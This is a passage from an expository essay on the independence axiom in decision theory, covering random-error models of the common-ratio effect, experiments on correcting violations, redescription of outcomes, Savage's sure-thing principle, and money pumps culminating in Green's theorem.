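The payment method may also matter. Hey and Lotito paid for one randomly chosen problem, as did Hey and Panaccione, and this turns the whole experiment into one large decision tree. A thoroughly resolute person who respected reduction would have made a single plan for all 27 problems in Rome, but the analysis assumes that people planned each problem separately. The people classified as resolute must therefore have stuck to a plan across the two stages of each problem while ignoring the other 26. People could well do this, but they would be obeying something like separability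 between problems while violating it within each one.

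## Telling a violation from random error or a mistake

People often change their answer when they face the same risky question again. Fishburn's condition treats every recorded choice as a real preference, so one slip can make an expected-utility maximizer look like a violator. In common-ratio experiments, slips push the results in the direction that Kahneman and Tversky found, rather than cancelling out when many people answer.

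### How random errors produce a common-ratio effect

In a common model of error, an agent misjudges each lottery's expected utility by a random amount and picks whichever lottery seems better. In the logit version, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)), where d = U(A) − U(B)

and s sets the size of the errors. If the lotteries are equally good, the agent picks each half the time. The larger the difference, the more reliably it picks the better one.

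Suppose that nothing has utility 0, $3,000 has utility 0.85, $4,000 has utility 1, and s is 0.025.

| Pair | Expected utilities | Difference | Chance of choosing the $3,000 option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.05 | 88% |
| 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.2125 and 0.20 | 0.0125 | 62% |

Dividing the winning chances by four also divides the difference in utility by four, but the errors stay the same size, so the agent's choices become closer to 50–50. If its errors in the two choices are independent, it has a 33% chance of switching from the safe option to the risky one and only a 7% chance of switching the other way. A group of such agents would show a strong common-ratio effect, although their preferences all satisfy independence.

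A logit agent never picks the worse option more than half the time, but the majority choice in a group of such agents can still reverse. Suppose $3,000 has utility 0.875 for two thirds of a group and 0.5 for the rest. Then 64% choose the sure $3,000, but only 47% choose the 25% chance of it. The majority reverses because the larger subgroup is less consistent in the second choice, while the smaller one still nearly always picks the alternative.

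Logit errors can't cut the share choosing the safe option by more than half, whatever the mix of preferences, because people who prefer that option still choose it at least half the time and people who prefer the gamble choose the safe option more often than before. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, the share fell from 80% to 35%. Errors could explain a fall to 40%, and chance could explain the other five points.

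Other kinds of error don't have this effect. In Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's random expected utility model, the agent's utility function varies from one choice to the next, but the agent always picks the better option by its current function. Scaling down the chances doesn't change which option is better, so the agent picks the safe option equally often in both pairs. An agent that presses the wrong button at a fixed rate also picks the safe option equally often in both.

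Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that random expected utility is the better version of the theory for agents whose choices vary. A logit agent sometimes chooses dominated lotteries, and its momentary rankings almost never satisfy independence. But this mainly concerns which agents to call expected-utility maximizers. Real people choose dominated lotteries too, and we still need to know whether logit errors produced their answers.

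### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by eliciting amounts of money. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they paired two kinds of task:

- Name the sure sum that is as good as, say, an 80% chance of $30.
- Name the sum for which a 25% chance of getting it is as good as a 20% chance of $30.

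An expected-utility maximizer names the same sum in both tasks, because the sum's utility must be 0.8 times the utility of $30 in each. Someone with a real common-ratio preference names a higher sum in the second task, because the gamble becomes relatively more attractive to them when both chances shrink. Errors make the second answer more variable but don't necessarily raise or lower it.

The researchers found no systematic common-ratio preference, although individuals differed a good deal. They also gave the same people ordinary paired choices, and showed that noise can generate a common-ratio effect even in people without the preference. They conclude that, without strong assumptions about noise, we can infer little about such a preference from the earlier experiments, including the 85 designs in which Blavatskyy and colleagues counted a common-ratio effect. The choices in those experiments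 are therefore weaker evidence against expected utility than they seemed, though the participants may still have violated it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that average valuations can mislead too. Suppose utility is the square root of money. Without errors, the answer to both tasks is $19.20. With errors, each answer is the square of a noisy utility, so the average answer is too high. The errors also have four times the effect on this utility in the second task, where the chances are a quarter as large. If the errors in this utility have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first task, the average answers are $19.45 and $23.20.

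The bias in this example favours finding a common-ratio preference, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found none. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the errors in each task can be of any size, a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer could produce any pair of averages. Counting how often the second sum is higher avoids this problem, but it can still mislead if the errors are lopsided or correlated in certain ways.

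One recommendation is to return to choices and compare majorities. On this test, a violation requires most choices to favour the safe option in one pair and the risky option in the other. Of the 143 earlier designs, 41% show the common-ratio effect by this standard and 7% show the reverse. In the choices that McGranaghan and colleagues collected, both figures are 10%.

The majority test works well for one agent's repeated choices, or for a group with similar tastes. It fails for the mixed group described above, whose majority choice reversed even though no one violated expected utility. But a test that allowed for every such mixture would be almost useless. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated choices by a prospect-theory agent, such a test detected the violation in 3 of 10,000 runs, while the majority test detected it in 9,727.

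How often an agent reverses its choice also depends on the questions. Experimenters have usually set the sure sum at 75% to 100% of the gamble's average payoff, but McGranaghan and colleagues tested a wider range. Another simulated prospect-theory agent reversed its choice in only 383 of 3,645 possible common-ratio questions, so a low rate of reversals across many questions doesn't rule out a real preference.

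Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, used response times to separate preferences from errors. They had 115 students in Zurich choose between the lotteries in 18 pairs, and repeated each pair 11 times. People tend to choose faster when they have a stronger preference. The researchers therefore inferred that a student preferred an option only if, for every cutoff time, the student chose it at least as often as the other option among the choices made within that time. If an option is chosen more often overall but less often among the fastest choices, errors that favor it might explain its lead.

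This method identified a preference in 89% of cases. Depending on the set of lotteries, 9% to 14% of people with identifiable preferences in both common-ratio pairs preferred the risky option to a sure sum, and 52% to 65% preferred it when the chances were scaled down. In two of the three sets, the safe option's share fell by more than half, which exceeds the limit for logit errors, though not by much. The method needs fewer assumptions than a logit model, but it does assume that errors average zero within each pair and that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger.

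In a follow-up, *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan and colleagues studied both effects across many prizes and probabilities and found regularities that neither expected utility nor its leading rivals explain.

### Pairs with equal differences

Lim and Strzalecki keep the choices but change the lotteries. Logit errors create a common-ratio effect because the difference in expected utility shrinks from one pair of lotteries to the other. Using pairs with the same difference in probabilities between the safe and risky lotteries can prevent this.

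Allais's common-consequence questions already have this property, since L1 − L2 equals L3 − L4. The difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs for any utility function, so a logit agent picks the safer option equally often in each. A group with mixed tastes does too, because each member's choice rate is the same in both pairs. Logit errors therefore can't explain the common-consequence effect found in some experiments.

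For the common-ratio questions, Lim and Strzalecki propose replacing the first gamble:

| Pair | Safe option | Risky option | Risky option's advantage in average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $3,000 for sure | 80% chance of $4,000 | $200 |
| Modified | $3,000 for sure | 20% chance of $4,000, 75% chance of $3,000 | $50 |
| Scaled-down | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 | $50 |

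An experimenter would compare choice rates in the modified pair with those in the scaled-down one. Both random expected utility and expected utility with logit errors predict equal rates, but all seven versions of prospect theory that Lim and Strzalecki simulated predict a difference. Some agents who violate expected utility could pass by coincidence, so Lim and Strzalecki suggest repeating the test with slightly different lotteries.

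But the new questions test a different part of independence. Replacing the modified pair's shared 75% chance of $3,000 with a 75% chance of nothing gives the scaled-down pair. The two pairs therefore form a common-consequence question, which can't distinguish a failure of betweenness from a failure of homotheticity. We can't test homotheticity by itself while keeping the difference between the lotteries the same in both pairs, because mixing both lotteries with the worst outcome always shrinks that difference.

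Betweenness violations are easier to distinguish from logit errors. Let M be the half-and-half mixture of lotteries A and B. The difference in expected utility between A and M equals the difference between M and B, so an expected-utility maximizer with logit errors chooses A over M as often as M over B. Someone who likes mixtures tends to choose M from both pairs.

Prelec's lotteries weren't evenly spaced in this way, but logit errors can't explain his result. 76% of his students chose the mixture D over C, and C over E. An expected-utility maximizer could make both choices only by making at least one error or being indifferent. If nobody chooses the worse option more than half the time, we should expect at most 50% of people to make both choices. Random error is therefore a bigger problem for the evidence against homotheticity than for Prelec's evidence against betweenness.

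Lim and Strzalecki also work out which choice rates are possible in a population of error-free expected-utility maximizers with different utility functions. If C − D is any positive multiple of A − B, the share choosing C over D must equal the share choosing A over B. Another condition links three choices. For example, if 80% choose A over B and 70% choose B over C, at least 50% must have both preferences and therefore choose A over C. Conditions of this type fully characterize such populations for up to four questions, but not for five or more. Logit errors can violate these conditions when utility differences are unequal.

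The equal-difference design can also fail if the size of the errors depends on the lotteries. A sure sum may be easier to evaluate than a gamble. Suppose the utility difference is 0.05 in both pairs, but the error scale s is 0.025 in the pair with a sure sum and 0.05 in the other. The agent then picks the safe option 88% of the time in the first pair and 73% in the second, without violating expected utility. Some evidence supports this concern, since Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could identify preferences in 93% of pairs with a sure sum and 86% of scaled-down pairs. Errors in perceiving probabilities could cause similar trouble. Experimenters could reduce the risk by leaving sure sums out of both pairs.

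### Thousands of choices by three monkeys

If errors vary in size but never make an agent choose the worse option more than half the time, the majority test still works for that agent, but we need many repetitions to apply it. An agent that picks an option 60% of the time in the long run has about a 25% chance of picking it less often than the alternative in 11 tries, and about a 2% chance in 101 tries.

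Few people would carefully answer the same question 101 times, but monkeys will make hundreds of choices a day for juice. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) trained three macaques for more than 10,000 trials to read gambles from bars on a screen. A bar's height showed the amount of juice and its length the probability. The monkeys then used a joystick to choose between gambles on 0, 0.25 and 0.5 ml of juice, in both common-ratio and common-consequence tests. They received the result of every choice immediately, so the experiment didn't depend on paying for one randomly selected answer.

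The monkeys' majority choice reversed in 8% of tests. The researchers counted a reversal only if the majority was statistically significant in each direction, so random error should rarely produce one. Smaller changes in preference were more common, at 46%.

The measure of these smaller changes, which combines the probabilities of switching in each direction, equals half the difference between the two choice rates. The logit agent in the first table would therefore score about 0.13, half the gap between 88% and 62%, without violating independence. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues acknowledge that changes in their common-ratio tests needn't be violations. Changes in the common-consequence tests are better evidence of a violation, because the options in both pairs differ in expected utility by the same amount. The researchers also found that a model with distorted probabilities fitted the monkeys'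 choices better than expected utility did. They suggest that long experience with the gambles may explain why outright reversals were so rare.

### Do people stand by their violations?

A violation that random error can't explain may still be a mistake, meaning the person would change their choices after understanding the violation. The statistician Leonard Savage made Allais's choices himself, then reversed one and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

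In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, reconsider choices that conflicted with rules they had adopted. Participants first saw abstract rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries, and decided whether to let each rule make a later choice for them or to make that choice themselves. They then answered 33 lottery questions that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

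Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule to measure the pressure to agree. For transitivity, the opposite rule gives lottery C instead of A to someone who chose A over B and B over C.

| Rule | Adopted it | Adopted its opposite | Conflicts with the rule | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 9% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
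| Choosing the same way when a question repeats | 85% | 5% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 11% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Choosing the same option after an unchosen one disappears | 83% | 12% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 14% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 15% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |

The last three columns give shares of the conflicts, and the few remaining cases involved other changes. Branch independence is another name for translation independence, which the common-consequence effect violates.

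Adopting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. The violation rate was 30% for rules they had adopted and 24% for rules they had rejected, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

Pressure to agree doesn't explain the overall results. People rarely adopted the opposite rules, and when their choices conflicted with one, they dropped the rule in 35% of cases and changed their choices to fit it in 20%. When their choices conflicted with any of the six genuine rules, they dropped the rule in 13% of cases and changed their choices in 47%. People who violated transitivity usually corrected their choices, which suggests that many of those violations were mistakes.

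The evidence for independence is much weaker. In the laboratory, people changed their choices to fit independence in 34% of conflicts and to fit its opposite in 24%, but only 29 conflicts involved the opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a simpler online version with 500 people. Three quarters adopted independence and one quarter adopted its opposite, so people found independence more appealing in the abstract. But when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit in 31% of cases for both rules. People who adopt such an odd rule as the opposite of independence may be less attentive, which makes the groups hard to compare. Still, the online revisions give no reason to think that people changed their choices because they saw the merits of independence.

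Online participants also took a test of whether they question tempting but wrong answers, and those who scored above average weren't especially likely to side with independence. When their choices conflicted with the rule, they changed the choices to fit it in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%, compared with 36% and 17% for those who scored below average. Nielsen and Rehbeck add that in 1974 Amos Tversky and the psychologist Paul Slovic saw few people revise their choices, even after reading arguments about their violations.

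People who kept their choices may not have been deliberately rejecting independence. They also left 49% of their conflicts with dominance unresolved, and probably few of them would defend choosing a plainly worse lottery. Both rules involve comparing probabilities across lotteries, so some people may not have understood the conflict. Others may have been tired. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged $1 for choosing without a rule, people adopted more rules and had more conflicts to review. They left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

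Other ways of identifying mistakes give conflicting answers. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared testing for specific misconceptions, asking people how confident they were, and checking whether they behaved the same way in a related problem where that behaviour was objectively wrong. Each method implied that a different set of risky choices was mistaken.

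## How the description of outcomes decides which axiom fails

Someone who makes Allais's choices, and stands by both after seeing the conflict, can still deny violating independence. Getting nothing from L2 means having given up a sure million, whereas getting nothing from L4 was likely from the start. If these count as different outcomes, the choices violate no axiom.

### Two kinds of nothing

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines this defence in the version with numbered tickets. A person who takes L2 and draws ticket 1 gets "nothing with regret". We can assign that outcome a utility of −r, ordinary nothing a utility of 0, a million a utility of m, and 5 million a utility of 1.

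- Choosing L1 over L2 now requires m > 0.10 + 0.89m − 0.01r, which means m > (10 − r)/11.
- Choosing L4 over L3 still requires m < 10/11.

For any positive r, some values of m allow both choices. If m is 0.87, for example, r has to be more than 0.43, so the regret must lower the person's utility by over 43% of the difference in utility between nothing and 5 million.

The problem is that redescribing outcomes can remove an apparent violation of any axiom. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses staying home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. These choices form a cycle if staying home is the same outcome both times. But Maurice would feel like a coward if he stayed home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we count that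 as a different outcome from staying home instead of visiting Rome, his choices fit a transitive ranking of four outcomes. We can do the same for any cycle. Once the description of each option includes the option that the agent turned down, no two choices share an option, so transitivity never applies.

If every feeling and circumstance can go into the description of an outcome, no behaviour can violate the independence axiom, and the axiom can't show that any behaviour is irrational. The statistician Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that, with regret in the description, "no longer is zero the same as zero". Broome later asked where such additions would end. Ihor Kendiukhov added a footnote to the same effect to *On The Independence Axiom* after several readers defended independence by redescribing outcomes.

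### When are two outcomes different?

Broome proposes counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's preferences are then transitive if it is reasonable to mind looking like a coward, and form a cycle if it isn't. Broome also considered letting people divide outcomes as finely as they like, while requiring them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in any way worth caring about. On either proposal, we have to judge what it is reasonable to care about before we can tell whether someone breaks an axiom.

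Broome's principle may suit a philosopher asking what rationality permits, but it is awkward for an observer diagnosing a particular agent. If Maurice has no fear of looking like a coward and simply never noticed the cycle, the principle would excuse him because of a motive he doesn't have. The philosopher James Dreier raised this objection and proposed asking whether the agent actually cares about the difference. Baccelli and Mongin prefer this proposal to Broome's principle but doubt that it would settle the Allais case, because people might say they feared regret without being able to say which outcomes it would affect.

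Mamou adds that the obvious question, about staying home, can miss the reason for an agent's choices. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but she stays home because Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed. Rome is therefore the option that needs two descriptions, and an observer who asked only about staying home would wrongly conclude that she has no excuse. To avoid such mistakes, the observer would have to ask about every option in every context, including comparisons that nobody could face.

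Even if an agent sincerely cites regret, regret may not explain Allais's choices. A regretful agent doesn't make those choices when the same ticket determines the outcomes of both L3 and L4, because taking L4 and drawing ticket 1 also means missing out on a million.

Disappointment explains Allais's choices better. In a theory by David Bell, people compare what they get with the lottery's average payoff. Getting $0 falls $1.39 million short of the average for L2 but only $0.5 million short for L4, so it is more disappointing in L2. But the value of $0 now depends on the rest of the lottery, which independence forbids for lotteries over money. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that neither feeling can explain Allais's choices while preserving independence.

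### What an observer has to fix in advance

Redescribing outcomes makes the axioms untestable only if we can invent the description after seeing the choices. Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest shows how a rule can make them testable again. The guest takes the middle slice of cake when offered three, but the smallest when offered only the smaller two. Nielsen and Rehbeck would have counted this as a violation, because removing a slice the guest hadn't chosen changed the guest's choice. The rule "leave the largest slice and take the next largest" explains both choices. It also predicts that the guest will take the second largest of four slices, so a guest who took the largest would refute it.

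Before the agent chooses, the observer therefore has to list the features that count as part of an outcome, and then apply the same list to every question. The observer should also have some evidence, other than the choices in dispute, that the agent cares about those features. The same outcomes must also recur across questions, unlike the prizes in randomly drawn questions.

The observer also needs to know which lottery the agent thinks each action leads to. Kendiukhov's follow-up essay, *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, stresses that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from lotteries and doesn't specify how actions map to them. Suppose a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. One agent treats its own decision to smoke as evidence that it has the lesion, so it assigns a higher probability of cancer to smoking. Another ignores this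 evidence because smoking doesn't cause the cancer. An observer who attributes one agent's probabilities to the other may infer violations that didn't occur.

A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* proposed a way to test the disappointment defence. The lotteries would pay a charity, and the person choosing would never learn the result. If people still made Allais's choices, disappointment couldn't be the reason. The reader worried that the answers would depend on how much the charity needed the money, but no utility function for money fits Allais's choices, so that need couldn't explain them. Someone could still explain them by guilt about gambling with a charity's income, so the features that count as part of an outcome have to be listed before the test.

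### The couple who would rather toss a coin

The researcher Scott Garrabrant describes a married couple, Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. The couple, treated as one agent, ranks lotteries by multiplying Alice's expected utility by Bob's. In this version, which uses invented utilities, California is worth 1 to Alice and 10 to Bob.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
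|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip between them | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.4 | 8.2 | 11.5 |
| 80% chance of California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If outcomes are just cities, the couple violates betweenness by ranking the coin flip above both. They also violate dominance, because they prefer Boston to Atlanta but don't want to shift the coin flip's probability from Atlanta to Boston. The last two rows follow Garrabrant's own story, in which Bob may get a job in California. The couple would choose Boston over Atlanta but plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, which violates independence.

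Suppose that outcomes also include how the couple reached the decision. "Boston after a fair toss" is then different from "Boston because Bob got his way", and the coin flip is no longer a mixture of the two sure options. If both cities are worth 5 after a fair toss, and Boston and Atlanta are worth 4 and 3 without one, the couple's choices between the cities and the coin flip fit expected utility. However, the theorem assumes that the couple can rank every lottery on these outcomes, including one that gives "Boston after a fair toss" with certainty. Nobody can offer that lottery, because a fair toss might have sent the couple to Atlanta.

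Garrabrant instead accepts that the couple violates independence, and he defends them for still caring about possibilities that chance has ruled out.

The two descriptions can imply different choices. A couple that multiplies utilities would slightly prefer a biased coin, with about a 42% chance of Atlanta, to a fair one, while a couple that cares about a fair procedure would presumably insist on 50–50. If an observer offered both coins, the couple's choice would be some evidence about which description was right.

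### One agent, several diagnoses

In 2026, *On The Independence Axiom* set off a dispute on the forum LessWrong about ergodicity economics. Ole Peters and other supporters recommend maximizing the long-run growth rate of wealth. The agent averages the change in the logarithm of its wealth if each bet changes wealth by a percentage, or the change in dollars if each bet adds or subtracts a fixed sum.

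Suppose an agent has $1,000, and a coin flip will turn this into $1,500 or $600. If the bet is to gain 50% or lose 40% each round, a win and a loss together leave the agent with 90% of what it had, so it refuses. If the bet is to gain $500 or lose $400 each round, the agent gains $50 per round on average, so it accepts.

Kendiukhov argues that this agent violates independence. In his example, two packages share a component C, which determines how wealth grows in the whole package. If C involves percentages, the agent might prefer the package in which it keeps its $1,000. If C involves fixed sums, it might prefer the package with the coin flip. Its preference depends on the shared component, which violates independence only if outcomes include the way wealth grows. If an outcome is just the agent's wealth after one flip, the agent both accepts and refuses the same lottery, so it has no single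 ranking of lotteries that could be tested for independence.

One commenter argued that the violated axiom is completeness, because no single calculation handles both percentage bets and fixed-sum bets. Kendiukhov replied that each bet can have its own calculation. But if one bet grows wealth by 2% a round and another by $50 a round, we can't compare those numbers directly, because counting in cents would turn the 50 into 5,000 and leave the 2% unchanged. So the objection holds unless the theory supplies a way to compare the two.

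Another commenter described an agent that puts percentage growth first and uses other considerations only to break ties. This makes some sense in the long run, since steady percentage growth eventually overtakes any fixed-sum growth. If the agent averages its scores at each level of priority, it satisfies completeness and independence. But it violates continuity, because it would give up any amount of fixed-sum growth for any chance of percentage growth, however small.

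Several others thought that the agent violates nothing and just maximizes the expected logarithm of its final wealth. We can check this by comparing the two agents:

| Coin flip | Growth-rate maximizer | Expected-log maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 50% or lose 40%, starting with $1,000 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Gain $500 or lose $400, starting with $1,000 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Gain $500 or lose $400, starting with $100,000 | Accepts | Accepts |

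The claim is right about percentage bets and about fixed-sum bets that are small compared with the agent's wealth, but wrong about the large fixed-sum bets in the middle row. A commenter responded that accepting such bets risks ruin, so an agent that wants its wealth to grow should refuse them. This is a good reason to prefer the expected-log rule, but it doesn't show that the two rules are the same. Kendiukhov grants that a utility function could fit the growth-rate maximizer if outcomes included how wealth grows, but thinks this would make the theory true by definition.

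### The sure-thing principle

In Savage's subjective expected utility theory, the agent forms its own probabilities and chooses between acts, each of which gives an outcome in every possible state of the world. Savage motivated his axioms with the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win.

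Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, analyse the two axioms that Savage drew from this idea:

- Separability across states: if two acts have the same outcomes in some states, changing those shared outcomes never changes which act the agent prefers.
- State-independence: if the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers getting the first in any set of states that it doesn't regard as negligible, with everything else held fixed.

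An agent can violate state-independence without violating separability, and vice versa. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain but sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun violates state-independence. They can still satisfy separability by adding up separate values for each kind of weather. A rank-dependent agent with its own probabilities can violate separability while ranking outcomes in the same order in every state.

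Baccelli and Hartmann prove that separability and state-independence also overlap. Both imply that if two acts each give a single outcome throughout some set of states, and agree elsewhere, the agent's preference between them doesn't depend on what they give elsewhere. Separability adds that if one act does better in some states and worse in others, what happens in the remaining states doesn't affect which act the agent prefers. State-independence adds that the agent ranks two outcomes the same way in a set of states as in all the other states.

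If we treat the tickets as states, Allais's choices violate the condition about conflicts. L1 pays more than L2 on ticket 1 and less on tickets 2–11. The agent resolves this conflict by choosing the safer option when the other tickets pay a million and the riskier one when they pay nothing. If it always prefers more money on any set of tickets, it satisfies the other two conditions.

Redescribing the outcomes removes some of these violations more easily than others. The umbrella owner no longer violates state-independence if the outcomes are "staying dry in the rain" and "carrying an umbrella for nothing". Savage's theory would then require acts that nobody could perform, however, such as one that keeps you dry in the rain on a sunny day. Allais's choices remain a violation even if the value of money varies from ticket to ticket, because L2 and L4 both pay nothing on ticket 1. To remove the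 violation, the description of what happens on ticket 1 has to mention what other tickets would have paid, which is the kind of consideration separability is meant to exclude.

Changing the description of the states can also change which axiom the choices violate. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a version of Ellsberg's problem with three balls in an urn. One is red, and each of the others is black or yellow. Ellsberg preferred to bet on red rather than black, but on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". If the states are the colours, adding yellow to both bets reverses the preference, which violates separability.

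Baccelli and Mongin connect these choices with second-order expected utility, in which the agent first considers what the urn might contain. In a simple version, the states are the four ways to colour the other two balls, and the agent considers these states equally likely. The outcome in each state is the chance of winning, and its utility is the square root of that chance.

| Bet | Chance of winning in each state | Expected utility |
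|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 |
| Black | 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.49 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1 | 0.80 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 0.82 |

The agent makes Ellsberg's choices and satisfies separability across these four states. But, like the agent that preferred the half-and-half urn, it violates reduction, because red and black are equally likely to win overall.

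## Which violations can be exploited, and on what assumptions

Some violations can be exploited in a single trade. An agent that violates dominance, for example, will pay to make its own chances worse. Violations of independence are harder to exploit, because the exploiter usually has to split a lottery into stages and trade with the agent both before and after some of the risk is resolved.

The three example agents show which violations allow which trades. With x as the chance of winning at least the middle prize and y as the chance of winning the best, their scores are

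- mixing-averse: ½x² + ½y²
- mixing-seeking: ½√x + ½√y
- weighted-utility: (0.6x + 0.4y) / (2 − x).

These agents have prizes but no money, so the exploiter takes some of their probability of winning instead. An agent has lost out if its starting lottery dominates the one it ends up with. All three agents respect reduction, and for now they are naive choosers, who don't foresee that their preferences will change.

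### A pump that can be repeated

The mixing-seeking agent starts with the middle prize for sure, which scores 0.5.

1. The exploiter offers to replace the sure prize with a coin flip. Heads gives an 80% chance of the middle prize, and tails gives a 19.2% chance of the best prize. The flip scores 0.507, so the agent accepts.
2. If the coin lands heads, the agent has an 80% chance of the prize it used to have for sure.
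3. If the coin lands tails, its 19.2% chance of the best prize scores 0.438. The exploiter offers a 78% chance of the middle prize instead, which scores 0.442, and the agent accepts.

Whichever way the coin lands, the agent has given up at least a fifth of its chance of the middle prize and gained nothing. The exploiter can then repeat the offers with every chance of winning scaled down, and this agent will accept them because it satisfies homotheticity. If it treats each round as the last, it has at most an 11% chance of the middle prize after ten rounds.

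The pump works only if the agent prefers a mixture to either of its parts, which the other two agents never do. The mixing-averse agent ranks a mixture of equally good lotteries below both of them, so it would want compensation for accepting the flip. The weighted-utility agent gives such a mixture the same score as its parts, so it won't give up any chance of winning to get it.

Real people may be exploitable through this kind of trade. Most of Prelec's students preferred lottery D to C and C to E, although D is equivalent to a 16 in 17 chance of C and a 1 in 17 chance of E. Suppose a student who owns C pays to swap it for D, and the exploiter runs D as a draw between C and E with those odds. A student who draws E will then pay to swap it for C. Either way, the student ends up with C again and has paid at least one fee. This works only if students value the two-stage draw as they value D,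 and people often violate this assumption, known as reduction.

### A pump that reverses a plan

The other pump works against all three agents, but only if the agent starts with a suitable lottery. *On The Independence Axiom* describes the general form, in which the agent pays to change its plan before a coin flip, then pays to change back afterwards.

Suppose the weighted-utility agent has a 25% chance of reaching a choice between the middle prize for sure and a 74% chance of the best prize. If it reaches the choice, it will take the sure prize, which scores 0.6, over the gamble, which scores 0.587. But before the draw it prefers to plan for the gamble, because an 18.5% chance of the best prize scores 0.102 and a 25% chance of the middle prize scores only 0.086. The agent will therefore pay to switch to the gamble before the draw, then pay to switch back if it reaches the choice.

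The mixing-averse agent has no common-ratio effect to exploit, so the exploiter needs a different lottery. This one gives the agent an even chance of the best prize and otherwise a choice between the middle prize and a 70% chance of the best. Beforehand, the agent prefers the plan to gamble, which it values at 0.723, against 0.625 for the plan to take the middle prize. When it reaches the choice, it takes the middle prize, which it values at 0.5, against 0.49 for the gamble. The mixing-seeking agent can reverse in the opposite direction, planning to take the middle prize and then choosing a gamble. The table includes the exploiter's charges.

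| | Weighted-utility | Mixing-averse | Mixing-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting lottery | 25% chance of the middle prize | 50% chance of the best prize, otherwise the middle prize | 50% chance of the best prize, otherwise a 30% chance of it |
| What it accepts before the draw | 22% chance of going on to a 74% chance of the best prize | 45% chance of the best prize, otherwise a 70% chance of it | 45% chance of the best prize, otherwise the middle prize |
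| Change in score | 0.086 to 0.089 | 0.625 to 0.697 | 0.806 to 0.835 |
| Swap after the draw | The gamble for a 99.5% chance of the middle prize | The gamble for a 99.5% chance of the middle prize | The middle prize for a 26% chance of the best |
| Change in score | 0.587 to 0.594 | 0.490 to 0.495 | 0.500 to 0.510 |
| Overall result | 21.9% chance of the middle prize | 45% chance of the best prize, 54.7% chance of the middle | 59.3% chance of the best prize, down from 65% |

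Each agent ends up with a lottery that its starting lottery dominates. Unlike the coin-flip pump, this one uses up the risk the agent started with, so the exploiter can't simply begin again.

Both pumps assume separability, since the agent, when making the later swap, has to ignore the outcomes that chance has ruled out. Machina objected that theorists who reject independence also reject separability, and *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this objection "quite compelling".

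### Green's theorem

The economist Jerry Green worked out exactly which preferences allow exploitation of this kind. In Green (1987), *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, prizes are sums of money, and the agent has continuous preferences that respect ordering, dominance and reduction. An outsider who knows those preferences trades with the agent as follows:

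1. The outsider offers a lottery in exchange for the agent's current wealth, which may be a fixed sum or itself uncertain. The agent accepts if it likes the lottery at least as much.
2. The outsider runs the lottery in stages that the agent can observe.
3. After any stage, the outsider can offer to replace whatever is left of the lottery. The agent accepts if it likes the replacement at least as much as what it would give up.

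The agent judges each offer without thinking about later ones. It loses if, viewed from the start, the probability distribution of its final wealth is dominated by that of its original wealth. Green also considers a stricter kind of loss, in which the agent never ends up with more than it would have had and sometimes ends up with less.

If the agent's original wealth can be uncertain, an agent that satisfies independence can never lose in this way. For any agent that violates independence, there is some uncertain starting wealth from which the outsider can inflict the stricter kind of loss, provided that the outsider can see how the original risk turns out and make offers that depend on the outcome. Green's proof uses the plan-reversal pump.

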